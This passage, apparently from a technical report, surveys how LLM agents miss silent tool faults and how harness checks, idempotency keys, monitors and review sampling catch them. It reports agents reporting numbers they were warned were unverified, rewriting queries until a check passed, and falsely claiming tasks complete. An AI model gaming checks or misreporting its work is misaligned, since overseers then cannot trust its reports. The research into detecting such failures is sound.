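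After a fault, agents rarely made three or more identical calls in a row (at most 1.8 per cent of trials). They called the same tool three or more times in a row, with or without changing the arguments, in 12.5 to 22.2 per cent of trials. There is no fault-free figure for comparison, and some tasks presumably need several calls to one tool anyway.

### When a warning helps

The extra line in the Claude pair's prompt was an instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what the agent expected. The agent noticed wrong values about as often with the line (59.6 per cent) as without it (60.6 per cent).

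An earlier paper, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. It tested models on 300 arithmetic problems, each accompanied by a broken calculator's output, which had a wrong digit, the wrong size or the wrong sign. The models tended to copy the wrong answer and invent a justification for it. Adding a disclaimer that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and a request to verify the output raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46 to 81 per cent when the model also had to write out its reasoning. Cohere's Command-R+ went from 60 to 84 per cent, while GPT-4, already at 86 per cent, gained only three points.

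Kraishan attributes the difference to Sun and colleagues' models judging a single output on request, while an agent has to spot the anomaly in the middle of a task. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit the other half of *Tools Fail*, in which two models that can process images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were asked to accept or reject the outputs of a simulated household robot's object detector and action planner. These models also judged single outputs on request, yet the disclaimer had very little effect. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, its score for judging the action planner was 57 out of 100 without the disclaimer and 55 with it.

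A better explanation might be that the models could do the sums themselves. The warning gave them a reason to use their own answers, but they had no other way to tell whether a robot's path was blocked. An agent that looks up an account balance is in a similar position to the robot's supervisor. It can look for contradictions or repeat the call, but it can't calculate the balance itself.

Models also lost nothing by being suspicious in the arithmetic test, because the calculator was always wrong. When Sun and colleagues mixed in an equal number of correct outputs and asked the models only to judge whether each output was correct, the warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results.

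A warning helped again in ToolMaze, a benchmark that Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tried on nine newer models. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, and its faults are either explicit or silent, and either temporary or permanent. The table gives the share of tasks that four of the models completed, with the silent fault affecting only the first call to a tool:

| Model | No fault | Silent fault, standard prompt | Silent fault, prompt with warning |
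|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 12.0% | 25.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5% | 9.5% | 9.3% |

ToolMaze's silent faults are designed to be easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write them and required that each be detectable by common sense or basic logic. Examples include negative prices, a count of ten beside an empty list, and weather for Tokyo in reply to a question about Beijing. A number that is 30 per cent too high would usually not meet that requirement.

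Their warning asked for a check and also told the agent that fields should be present and values reasonable, that other combinations of tools might work, and that it should stop and report if none did. Even when the errors were explicit and temporary, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate from 49 to 75.5 per cent. The model is unlikely to have overlooked half of the error messages, so much of the benefit probably came from knowing what to do next. Kraishan's line offered no such advice, and the agents' ordinary prompt already told them to keep going if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so both groups had some warning.

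So a warning seems to work when the agent has some way to recognise the fault and instructions for handling it. Nobody has tested this directly by varying how obvious the fault is while keeping the task and prompt the same. It is also unclear how often a warning would make an agent distrust good data, because Zhu and colleagues used theirs only in runs with faults.

### What recovery scores leave out

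The single-digit scores under ToolMaze's standard prompt look much worse than Kraishan's 58.8 per cent, although ToolMaze's faults are easier to spot. This is mainly because ToolMaze measures something different: an agent has to retry, find another route or stop, and gets no credit for only noticing the fault. In one published case, an agent recognised that the data was corrupt but called the next tool anyway. The standard prompt may encourage this, since it includes an instruction to complete every sub-task and no mention that stopping is allowed.

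ToolMaze's own harness also had a fault. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), which reuses the benchmark to test added checks, reports that models sometimes wrote several tool calls in one reply. The harness ran only the first call but kept the whole reply in the history, so the model's input on later turns included calls that had never been run. The paper corrected this for its own runs. It is unknown how much the fault lowered the scores in *When Tools Fail*.

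Zhu and colleagues also found that among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point gain in task completion but only a 4.9-point gain in recovery. Six models from four developers are too few to establish the exact slopes, but the gap is a reason for operators not to assume that a model much better at the task will be better at coping with faults by the same amount.

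Older models got much higher recovery scores in an easier test. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on short scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks, and judged success by the final state of the records. In its recovery tests, agents that only alternated reasoning with tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9 per cent), while agents that also reflected on their failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3 per cent). These tests counted only explicit errors as faults, so the figures cover only loud failures, and the paper does not measure whether agents noticed them.

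Gupta concludes that rate limits, where a service refuses requests after receiving too many, do the most harm. But agents passed 75 of 80 trials with rate limits (93.75 per cent) and 79 of 80 with timeouts (98.75 per cent), which is too small a difference to rank the faults. The gap between the two kinds of agent could also be due to chance.

Newer tests draw these distinctions better. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates faults that a retry can fix, faults that require a different tool, and faults that leave no way forward, so the agent should stop. *RITE* (2026), which covers shopping agents, limits silent errors to wrong values in the middle of a task to separate them from the agent's own planning mistakes. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) took its faults from real production incidents, and agents completed about two-thirds of the tasks despite them. But in roughly one in five of the runs where the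 researchers could trace the wrong value, it spread to later steps. Of the runs where it spread, the benchmark still recorded about two-thirds as successes.

### Whether agents know when they are wrong

An agent that misses a fault might still be less confident about the result, and an operator could then send its least confident work to a person. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on GAIA, which has 165 open-ended research tasks, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. This measures whether an agent can judge its finished work, rather than whether it can predict an error beforehand.

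An agent's confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks where it reports 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a successful task got a higher confidence score than a failed one. An agent that reports 70 per cent confidence every time and succeeds 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which results need checking.

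Recent models have become noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures, has generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Operators need discrimination to choose what to review, so stated confidence looks like a poor filter for open-ended work.

The same study found that most models scored close to the maximum for coping with injected faults, measured as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them. The faults were API, authentication and tool-calling failures, which would usually produce explicit errors, so the result is consistent with Kraishan's 91.3 per cent but is little evidence about how models handle plausible wrong values. Rabanser and colleagues also found reasoning models generally more reliable than others. This doesn't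 contradict Kraishan, because their reliability score combines consistency, robustness and confidence, and doesn't measure whether models notice failures.

The six models in Kraishan's study and those in ToolMaze are all smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026, so 58.8 per cent shouldn't go into a failure table as a current rate. A stronger model may well catch more contradictions, but it still can't detect that a share price is 30 per cent too high if nothing else in its input bears on the price. Evidence of faults like that has to come from outside the model.

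## Checks that make silent failures visible

The harness can often get this outside evidence by sending the same tool a few extra requests. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes SilentGuard, which does this for tools that answer queries. It checks whether a tool's answers agree with one another and can withhold an answer that fails the check. Researchers at Virginia Tech and the biotechnology company Genentech developed SilentGuard.

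### Silent failures in public APIs

The developers first tested how real services respond to small mistakes by sending read-only queries to 15 public research APIs, including the chemistry database ChEMBL and the wildlife database iNaturalist. They asked each API for a count with no filter, a count with the documented filter, and counts with two or three plausible but wrong filter names.

Ten APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with the success code HTTP 200. ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, 691 times the correct count. iNaturalist's smaller error, 18,185 instead of 11,212, may do more harm because a reader could easily believe it. Six of the 14 APIs the developers could test cut an oversized page of results short without an error, and three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently on at least one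 mistake.

The developers chose mistakes likely to cause trouble, so 11 in 15 is not the failure rate for ordinary requests. *SilentProbe* (2026), which studies the same problem in commercial APIs, argues that any estimate of its frequency will largely reflect which APIs the researchers sampled. But it also lists the discarded filter among its failure modes, so the problem isn't limited to research databases. The other five APIs in the SilentGuard survey rejected the wrong names with an error, which shows that an API's designers can prevent this failure.

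### The count identity

Suppose the manager of the refund shop asks an agent how many of June's orders were for lamps. The shop took 120 orders in June, each for one product, and 45 were for lamps. Every order either was for a lamp or wasn't, so the two groups must add up to the total:

lamps in June + other products in June = all orders in June

45 + 75 = 120

If the API ignores the product filter, it returns 120 for lamps and 120 for everything else. These add up to 240, but the total is 120, so the harness can detect the error without having the right answer, 45. A property that must hold if a result is correct, such as the two figures adding up to the total, is called an invariant.

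In general, if N is the number of records the API reports, C is one condition in the query and R is the rest of the query, then:

N(R and C) + N(R and not C) = N(R)

Testing only one condition can miss a fault. Suppose the API ignores the June filter instead, and the shop has taken 900 orders in total, 300 of them for lamps. The three queries now return 300, 600 and 900, which add up, so the check passes. The harness finds the fault only when it tests the June condition, because the API returns 300 lamp orders for June and 300 for outside June, but the total for lamps is also 300. SilentGuard therefore tests every condition in turn, which takes two extra queries per condition.

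The identity still holds under some faults. If the API matches the start of a word, a search for "lamp" might also count ten orders for lampshades. The API would then report 55 lamps and 65 other products, which still add up to 120. Consistently false answers would pass too, and no check that relies only on the API's answers can catch them. Checking the identity also can't detect that the agent forgot to send a condition.

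The identity can also fail when the count is right. If five orders have no product recorded, the API may leave them out of both groups, so the two counts add up to 115 (45 + 70), five short of the total. New orders can also arrive between queries, and some APIs handle ordinary filters correctly but mishandle "not". The developers call the check exact, but that is true only when none of these problems occurs. The identity held on all 25 live queries they tried, which is a small sample.

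### What happens after a failed check

For every tool result, SilentGuard's harness follows the same rule:

1. If the result passes, release it to the agent.
2. If it fails, repeat the call once and release the new result if that passes.
3. If it fails again on an exact check, withhold the value and tell the agent that the harness could not verify it.
4. If it fails again only on a learned check, leave the value visible and add a warning.

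A learned check is a rule inferred from past results, such as "prices are always positive", and the rule may be wrong. SilentGuard estimates the rule's false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of clean examples on which the rule held. The harness withholds a value only if this estimate is 1 per cent or less, which requires at least 98 examples. No learned check in the experiments had more than 52, so the harness withheld values that failed exact checks and warned about values that failed learned ones.

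The harness also rejects any final count that didn't come from a verified query, and after two rejections it reports that the count cannot be determined. The verified query must have at least as many conditions as any other query the agent sent. Otherwise the agent could get a valid count of all June orders and report it as the number of lamps.

### Warning compared with withholding

The developers tested this on 36 counting questions about a catalogue of 400 synthetic records, with six kinds of fault that recurred on every call. The catalogue returned only a number, so the agents could not inspect the records. These are the averages for seven open-weight models, whose developers publish them for download:

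| What the harness did | Wrong, with a fault | Correct, with a fault | Correct, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Warned, and the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

The 1.7 per cent is partly a result of the design, because the harness refuses to accept an unverified count and the developers chose faults that the check can detect. The warning's small effect is more surprising. The agents had evidently read it but gave the number anyway. Their average stated confidence was 0.43 after a warning and 1.00 on runs without a fault, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

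Permission to give no number made a large difference, but it did not prevent wrong answers in every model. Between 0 and 59 per cent of answers were wrong, depending on the model, compared with 73.3 per cent for a similar prompt without the check.

A further experiment separated evidence from enforcement. A language model judged each result, either with or without the results of the harness's extra queries. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or an instruction that the harness enforced. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

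| | Judge advises | Harness blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the check's results | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| With the check's results | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Neither evidence nor blocking helped much alone. The judge could not recognise a wrong count without the extra queries. With them, it flagged 82.4 per cent of the faulty runs, but when its verdict was only advice, the agents still reported the number in 77.4 per cent of flagged runs. This is the paper's best argument for letting the harness, rather than the agent, decide whether to report a number, because the judge and agents were the same in all four conditions.

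It also matters that the harness removes the failed value. When another version of the harness left the value visible but accepted only verified counts, 8.8 per cent of answers were wrong. About half of these errors came from agents that kept changing the query until it passed, then reported that count.

On three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 70.2 to 0.5 per cent. Sol had the highest rate of wrong answers without a guard, 89.4 per cent, but a warning alone reduced it to 11.3 per cent. Luna did slightly worse with the warning than without it. When the prompt told the three models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5 per cent, but accuracy on fault-free tasks dropped from 92.1 to 20.4 per cent, probably because the models mostly refused to answer. With SilentGuard, accuracy on those tasks was 98.1 per cent. Outsiders can't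 examine the logs, because the runs took place on Genentech's internal platform and company policy bars their release.

### The cost of withholding

SilentGuard mostly avoids wrong answers by giving no answer. The developers combined their results to estimate what would happen if faults occurred in a quarter of tasks. Out of 100 tasks, agents with no guard would get about 68 right and 22 wrong, and leave 10 unanswered. With SilentGuard, they would get 65 right and 2 wrong, and leave 33 unanswered. That is better for a shop that would pay out money on a wrong number, but perhaps not for someone who wants a rough estimate.

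SilentGuard performed less well on six fault types that the developers wrote after finalizing the design. In a test of the harness without a model, it reduced wrong answers from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9 to 19.0 per cent. The remaining wrong answers all came from faults that the check couldn't detect.

Having the harness recalculate the count by another method was unreliable. On the original faults, it gave the correct count 57.3 per cent of the time. On the new faults, it produced 102 wrong answers in 216 tasks and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so the safeguard itself added 49 fabricated successes.

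SilentGuard needs no extra model calls, but its queries take time. A run with a fault took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2, and the agent used nearly three times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) because it took more turns. Stopping at the first condition that fails catches as many faults with fewer queries.

### Published parameter lists

The developers also tried SilentGuard on nine real APIs, after changing one filter name in the documentation that the agents received. Across the seven open-weight models, SilentGuard reduced wrong counts from 89.8 per cent of runs without a guard to 21.3 per cent, and raised correct answers from 3.5 to 69.5 per cent.

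Nearly all of this gain came from a much simpler check. Many APIs publish a list of the parameters they accept, and the harness can reject a request that uses any other name. With this check alone, 21.0 per cent of answers were still wrong. The check turns a silent failure into a loud one before the request goes out, and because the error message includes the permitted names, the agent can often correct the request. The refund shop needs this check for its renamed customer filter, but it will only work if somebody keeps the list up to date.

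The check doesn't detect a filter inside a longer search string. On a gene database that takes filters this way, 57 per cent of answers were still wrong, compared with none on iNaturalist. The check also misses a bad value under a valid parameter name. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, every answer was wrong with the parameter list alone. Changing the date to see whether the count changed reduced wrong answers to 20 per cent, but only 2.9 per cent of answers were correct, because the agents mostly gave up.

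### Rules learned from past results

Many tools return records or text rather than counts, so there may be no exact identity to test. *Outcome Monitors* learns rules from fault-free runs. For the shop's order lookup, it might learn that the order number in the result matches the one in the request, the price is above zero, the status is one of five known words, and the delivery date is not before the order date. It accepts a rule only if there are enough examples and all of them obey it.

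When a result breaks a rule, the agent still receives it, along with a warning that names the broken rule and lists other tools that could do the same job. On difficult tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark, this raised completion from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent across four models.

The list of tools seems to have produced the gain. In a separate comparison, a warning without the list did no better than no warning, and adding the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. This may help explain why SilentGuard's plain warning, which flagged the count as unreliable but gave agents no other way to get it, was so weak. With a version that named recovery tools, 37.2 per cent of answers were wrong, about half as many as with the plain warning.

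Learned rules miss faults that look normal. In a test with faults based on Wu's incidents, the monitor detected about 46 per cent of them. On one model it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as numbers and dates, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. On SilentGuard's catalogue, the rules fired slightly less often on faulty runs than on clean ones, so using them to block faulty runs was useless.

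*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a similar limit for a check on the shape of tool results. The check raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46 per cent of injected corruption, but Dubey concludes that detecting plausible wrong values requires an outside reference. Dubey's system also returned failed runs to their last fact-gathering step and reran them from there, which recovered 45 per cent of failures, compared with 16 per cent in a control that only resampled.

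### Reading back a write

When a write (an action that changes something, such as a payment or an email) times out, the harness can check whether it went through before allowing another attempt. SilentGuard's developers list this kind of check but didn't test it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) combined it with unique keys in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. Their code also checks that the record is complete, because an invoice can exist but lack its amount.

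At the highest fault level, the method reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72 to 20 per cent on one task and from 76 to 20 per cent on another. The comparison favours the method because the unprotected agent had instructions to retry without checking. The study used one model and two simulated tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level.

Reading back can prevent duplicate actions when a write succeeds and only its confirmation is lost. In a larger test, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 trials with nine models on six simulated services. When the confirmation was lost in this way, the stronger models usually checked before retrying and duplicated the action in just 0.5 per cent of trials. However, their instructions said to perform each action exactly once.

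When the first request was still in transit, the same models checked for it, found nothing and often sent another, which produced duplicates in 56 per cent of trials. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25 per cent. When the network delivered a single request twice, the stronger models ended up with duplicates in 74 per cent of trials, because nothing prompted them to check.

Li proves that reading back can't solve the problem of late requests. Suppose an agent waits ten minutes, finds no payment and pays again. This is the right decision if the first request was lost. But if the request was only slow and arrives after 11 minutes, the agent would have seen the same things before paying again. An agent that pays again in the first case must therefore also pay again in the second, and the customer gets two payments.

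Waiting solves this only if the delay has a known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds completed 99 per cent of tasks without repeating an action, while one that waited 60 seconds did so for 43 per cent. When delays ranged up to two hours, the rate with a one-hour wait was only 84 per cent.

Reading back can also lead to more duplicates. Duplicates were less common for writes that agents could not check (13 per cent) than for writes they could (28 to 31 per cent), because agents that could not check usually asked the human operator. This operator was simulated and always told the truth, so duplicates might be more common in a real shop. Li also tested a guard that told the agent it would verify before any retry. With the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often, and its duplicates from late requests rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

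The agent's final message is no substitute for a check. Agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of trials with a duplicate.

### Unique keys against double payment

An idempotency key is a unique label attached to a request. The service carries out the action once for each key and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. A late or repeated request then does no harm, so nobody has to work out whether the first one succeeded.

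When Li made every write accept a key, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. Agents attached keys in 98 per cent of trials with a fault. The remaining duplicates occurred when the first attempt had no key or the agent changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1". It is probably safer for the harness to create one key per refund and reuse it for retries. Where keys were missing, automatic retries in the software beneath the agent, a common default, cut the share of tasks completed without repetition from 72 to 50 per cent.

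The shop must also choose what the key identifies. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes that every write tool require a key based on selected inputs and, by default, return the first result whenever the same key is repeated within 24 hours. If the shop used only the order number and the amount, the three £150 refunds on one order would share a key. The service would pay the first and return its successful result for the other two, leaving the customer £300 short with no error. The key should also include the returned item.

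Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) warns that the longest possible delay between attempts must fit within the time the provider keeps the key. If the provider keeps keys for 24 hours and the shop retries a refund after a three-day outage, the customer may receive the refund twice.

Even if a service documents a key, some routes to the service may not require one. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined a checkout system that required a key on its ordinary web interface but not on its interface for agents, and showed in a formal model that repeating a request through the agent interface could repeat the payment. The shop can check for this by sending the same refund twice in the provider's test system, through the interface its agent uses.

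### Freshness and source

A read-back can fail because the data it returns is old. In Li's trials with lost confirmations, agents that checked before resending duplicated the action 13.4 per cent of the time when the records lagged, compared with 0.8 per cent when the records were current. In a matched set of trials, removing the statements about lag from the tool descriptions raised the duplication rate from 22 to 34 per cent. Telling the agent how old a result may be therefore seems worthwhile.

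Labeling each text with the time it was retrieved wouldn't reveal that the shop's refund policy is outdated, because the old policy would carry today's date. The harness would need to compare the policy's version number with the one on the shop's official page and withhold the text if they differ. Li's trials are about delays in recording new actions, so they aren't evidence for this kind of check.

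The harness can also check where the contents of an answer came from. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that withholds any answer containing a number found in no tool result. This could catch an invented payment reference, but not a wrong price returned by a tool. Taken literally, the rule would also reject a correct total of £450 for three £150 refunds, because no tool returned that number. The paper reports tests of the whole monitor on several models and concludes that it is a low-overhead filter for execution errors, but these tests provide little evidence about the number check alone.

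A more general safeguard is to have the harness label each passage with its source, such as "customer's email" or "error log". In Wu's nightly job, ordinary code could then have rejected anything from the error log before the second model saw it. A label that only the model reads would protect less well, since the agents in SilentGuard's tests read explicit warnings and reported the numbers anyway.

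## Finding silent failures in live use

Unique keys, read-backs and source labels all deal with one action or result at a time. They don't help if the nightly job never starts, if the agent's answers get slightly worse every week, or if a wrong answer agrees with everything the harness can query. To find those failures, an operator has to look at whole traces, at many runs together, or at records the agent didn't write. Each method has its own gaps:

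| Method | What it reads | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace checks | Every step of one run | Skipped steps; claims with no matching action | Plausible wrong values; runs that never began |
| Comparison across runs | Measurements from many runs | Sudden or gradual change | Faults present in every run |
| Planted test cases | The reply to a request with a known answer | Faults that affect that kind of request | Faults confined to other requests |
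| Language-model judge | The final reply, or the whole trace | Errors visible in what it reads | Errors with no evidence in what it reads |
| Human review of samples | A selection of finished tasks | Errors nobody anticipated | Rare errors; errors the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| User complaints | What users report | Harm that users notice | Errors that users believe or don't mention |
| Reconciliation | The agent's record and an independent one | Missing, extra or altered actions | Errors that both records share |
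| Missing-activity alarm | Time since the last expected event | Work that never ran | Work that ran and achieved nothing |

### Work that never ran

A missing-activity alarm goes off when an expected event hasn't happened by a deadline. The shop's reconciliation job could send a message to an outside service whenever it finishes, and the service could call someone if no message has arrived by four in the morning.

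For work without a timetable, the deadline depends on how busy the agent is. If the shop's 500 refunds a day arrive at random but at a steady rate, about seven arrive every 20 minutes, and the chance of none arriving in that time is e⁻⁷, or about 0.1 per cent. A day has 72 such periods, so an alarm that checks each one would give a false alarm about once a fortnight. The shop would need a longer deadline at night, when fewer refunds arrive.

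The alarm should run on a different machine from the assistant it monitors. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, a follow-up to the record of 22 incidents, Wu (2026) points out that a watchdog on the assistant's own computer stops when that computer sleeps. Someone also has to install the alarm. A weekly monitor for software upgrades existed only in the assistant's documentation for four months because nobody had put it on the schedule.

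A job can also run on time and achieve nothing. Two of Wu's jobs called the program that saves notes with options it didn't understand. The program threw away the content, saved a note containing only the name of the first option, printed "recorded" and returned success. It saved 327 of these notes in about five months, which fed into the weekly review and the nightly analysis. Wu found them while checking something else, when a count that should have been positive came back as zero.

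Reconciliation deliberately looks for such gaps. For example, the footer of Wu's nightly analysis listed the number of sources the model had read as 19, but four of them had never reached it. Counting the sources in the model's input would have exposed the difference. The two records have to be independent, so the shop compares the agent's reports with payments from its bank account rather than with the agent's own log. The comparison also has to remain meaningful. One of Wu's jobs checked its output using the ratio of rated items to input items, which a format change had made meaningless four months earlier. The job eventually discarded a sound report and sent the user an alert instead.

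Unfinished work may be the most common silent failure and the easiest to detect. Most of the failures examined in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) were omissions, in which the agent stopped before completing the task. In Dubey's tests, a simple completion check caught all seven runs that ended early without an error, while statistical monitors caught one of three fabrications, though these numbers are tiny. *Structural Baselines* also recommends scoring any monitor by how much it improves on the best rule that ignores content. This seems sensible, because a rule such as flagging every unusually short trace might do nearly as well as an expensive monitor.

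### Known answers and slow decline

A planted test case is a request whose correct answer the operator already knows. The shop could keep a test customer with an order due on Thursday and have a program ask the agent about it every hour. If the order lookup starts returning empty results for everyone, the test fails within the hour. If the fault affects one request in 50 at random, the program needs 50 tests on average to detect it, or about two days. If the fault affects only orders with several items and the test order has one, the test never detects it.

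Test cases also go out of date. A weekly health check in Wu's system passed for three months while it tested the last fallback model as if it were the main one.

Comparing many runs makes a gradual decline easier to see, but it can't reveal a fault present in every run, such as the misread documents in Boston and colleagues' audit agent. The choice of measurement also matters. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a case in which an agent's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of its outputs fell 6.5-fold. It also cites a finding that no standard metric detects more than two of seven failure modes seen in production. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) attributes such gaps to standard metrics that take snapshots, average over all cases and capture only the surface. However, its table of which metric detects which failure seems to rest on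 judgements about what each metric would reveal, which are weaker evidence than measured detection rates.

Wu's nightly analysis got worse when it began taking nearly all its citations from a single month, because the program read only one end of the archive. No accuracy score would have shown this, and Wu noticed it by reading the results. The first repair passed 22 new tests but only moved the bias to the other end of the archive. The assistant now counts the months cited each night and raises an alarm if there are fewer than three, or if one month accounts for more than 80 per cent of the citations.

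Comparing each period with a fixed baseline is safer than comparing it with the period before. If accuracy falls by half a percentage point a week, no weekly comparison looks alarming, but after a year accuracy has fallen by 26 points. Reviewers also need large samples. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they have to review about 430 tasks from each period.

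### How many tasks to review

Suppose a failure affects a share p of tasks, and a reviewer reads n tasks picked at random. Each task has a chance of 1 − p of being free of the failure, so the chance that the reviewer sees no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, that must be 0.05 or less, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of tasks affected | Tasks to review |
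|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 149,786 |

When the share p is small, n is roughly 3/p. The last row is the shop's second payment that the nightly job also misses. At 500 refunds a day, somebody would have to read every refund for 300 days to reach that row's n.

The formula optimistically assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently label 80 conversations with their company's food-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, but they agreed on only eight of these. They disagreed on eight others, seven of which had genuine defects that one person had missed. If a reviewer recognises only half of the failures, p in the formula becomes p/2, and the sample needed to catch a 0.5 per cent failure rises from 598 to 1,197.

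Random sampling is particularly bad at finding failures that are rare and severe. Suppose the shop makes 15,000 refunds a month, of which 300 are above £200, and a fault sends nine of those 300 to the wrong account. A random sample of 598 refunds has about a 30 per cent chance of including at least one of the nine. If the reviewer instead reads 100 of the large refunds and 490 of the others, the chance rises to about 98 per cent, with slightly less work. To estimate the overall failure rate from this sample, the shop has to count each failure among the large refunds as three, because the reviewer read one in three of them, and each failure among the others as 30, because the reviewer read one in 30. The 490 ordinary refunds are still worth reading because sampling by risk can only account for risks that somebody has thought of.

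Software can also do the weighting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the records show that it hasn't. The main data were 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words in each run and ranked the runs by how suspicious they looked. The top 10 per cent contained 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with about 10 per cent for a random sample of the same size. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms.

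The best language-model judge found only 13 per cent of false successes when flagging the same share of runs. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judge because nearly half the runs in its test set were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found little more than a fifth of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. But the published figures imply that the judge also flagged about 8 per cent of genuine successes, so it would have been little better than random sampling whatever the proportion of false successes.

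Advani attributes this to the agents' confident closing messages, which judges treat as evidence that the work is done. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. On new tasks of a familiar kind, the classifier ranked a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 67% when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so a shop would have to label some of its own runs before using it.

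### What users report

Complaints reveal only the failures that users notice and bother to mention. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 63 per cent. In 79 per cent of the conversations with failures, users gave no sign that anything was wrong, and their reactions made the failure clearly visible in only 12 per cent.

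The 79 per cent needs some qualification because in most of the conversations the user wrote only one message, and so had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of a problem in about half of the failures. A further test with newer models found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. It used only single-message conversations, so it can't show whether today's users complain more.

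*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that 85.6 per cent of failures were invisible among the users least skilled with AI, compared with 22.1 per cent among highly skilled users. A shop that switches its agent from serving staff to serving the public might therefore get fewer complaints even if the agent makes more errors.

### Judges and false alarms

A language-model judge can read far more runs than a person, but its detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk with a scripted agent that always acts correctly, then copied its runs and put one fault in each copy. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, the customer gets the same message whether or not the agent made the required eligibility check before issuing a refund.

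A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because the requests and replies were identical, so it had not detected any of the faults. Over all 100 clean runs, it raised 33 false alarms. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the matching clean runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones.

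When the same model read the whole trace with instructions to check every step, it caught all the faults of those four kinds and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. It was poor at checking the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, and the model flagged one of these promises every time, but the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. A smaller model given the same instructions flagged all 100 clean runs as faulty. Fixed rules applied to the trace, with no language model, caught every fault of four kinds but none of the other two, and raised no false alarms.

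Even a fairly low false-alarm rate is a problem when failures are rare. If a judge flags a share s of faulty runs and a share f of clean ones, and a share p of all runs is faulty, then:

share of flags that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose the shop has a judge that flags 82.4 per cent of faulty runs and 13.9 per cent of clean ones. If five of a day's 500 refunds (1 per cent) are faulty, the judge will flag about four of them, along with about 69 of the 495 clean refunds. Only about one flag in 18 will be correct.

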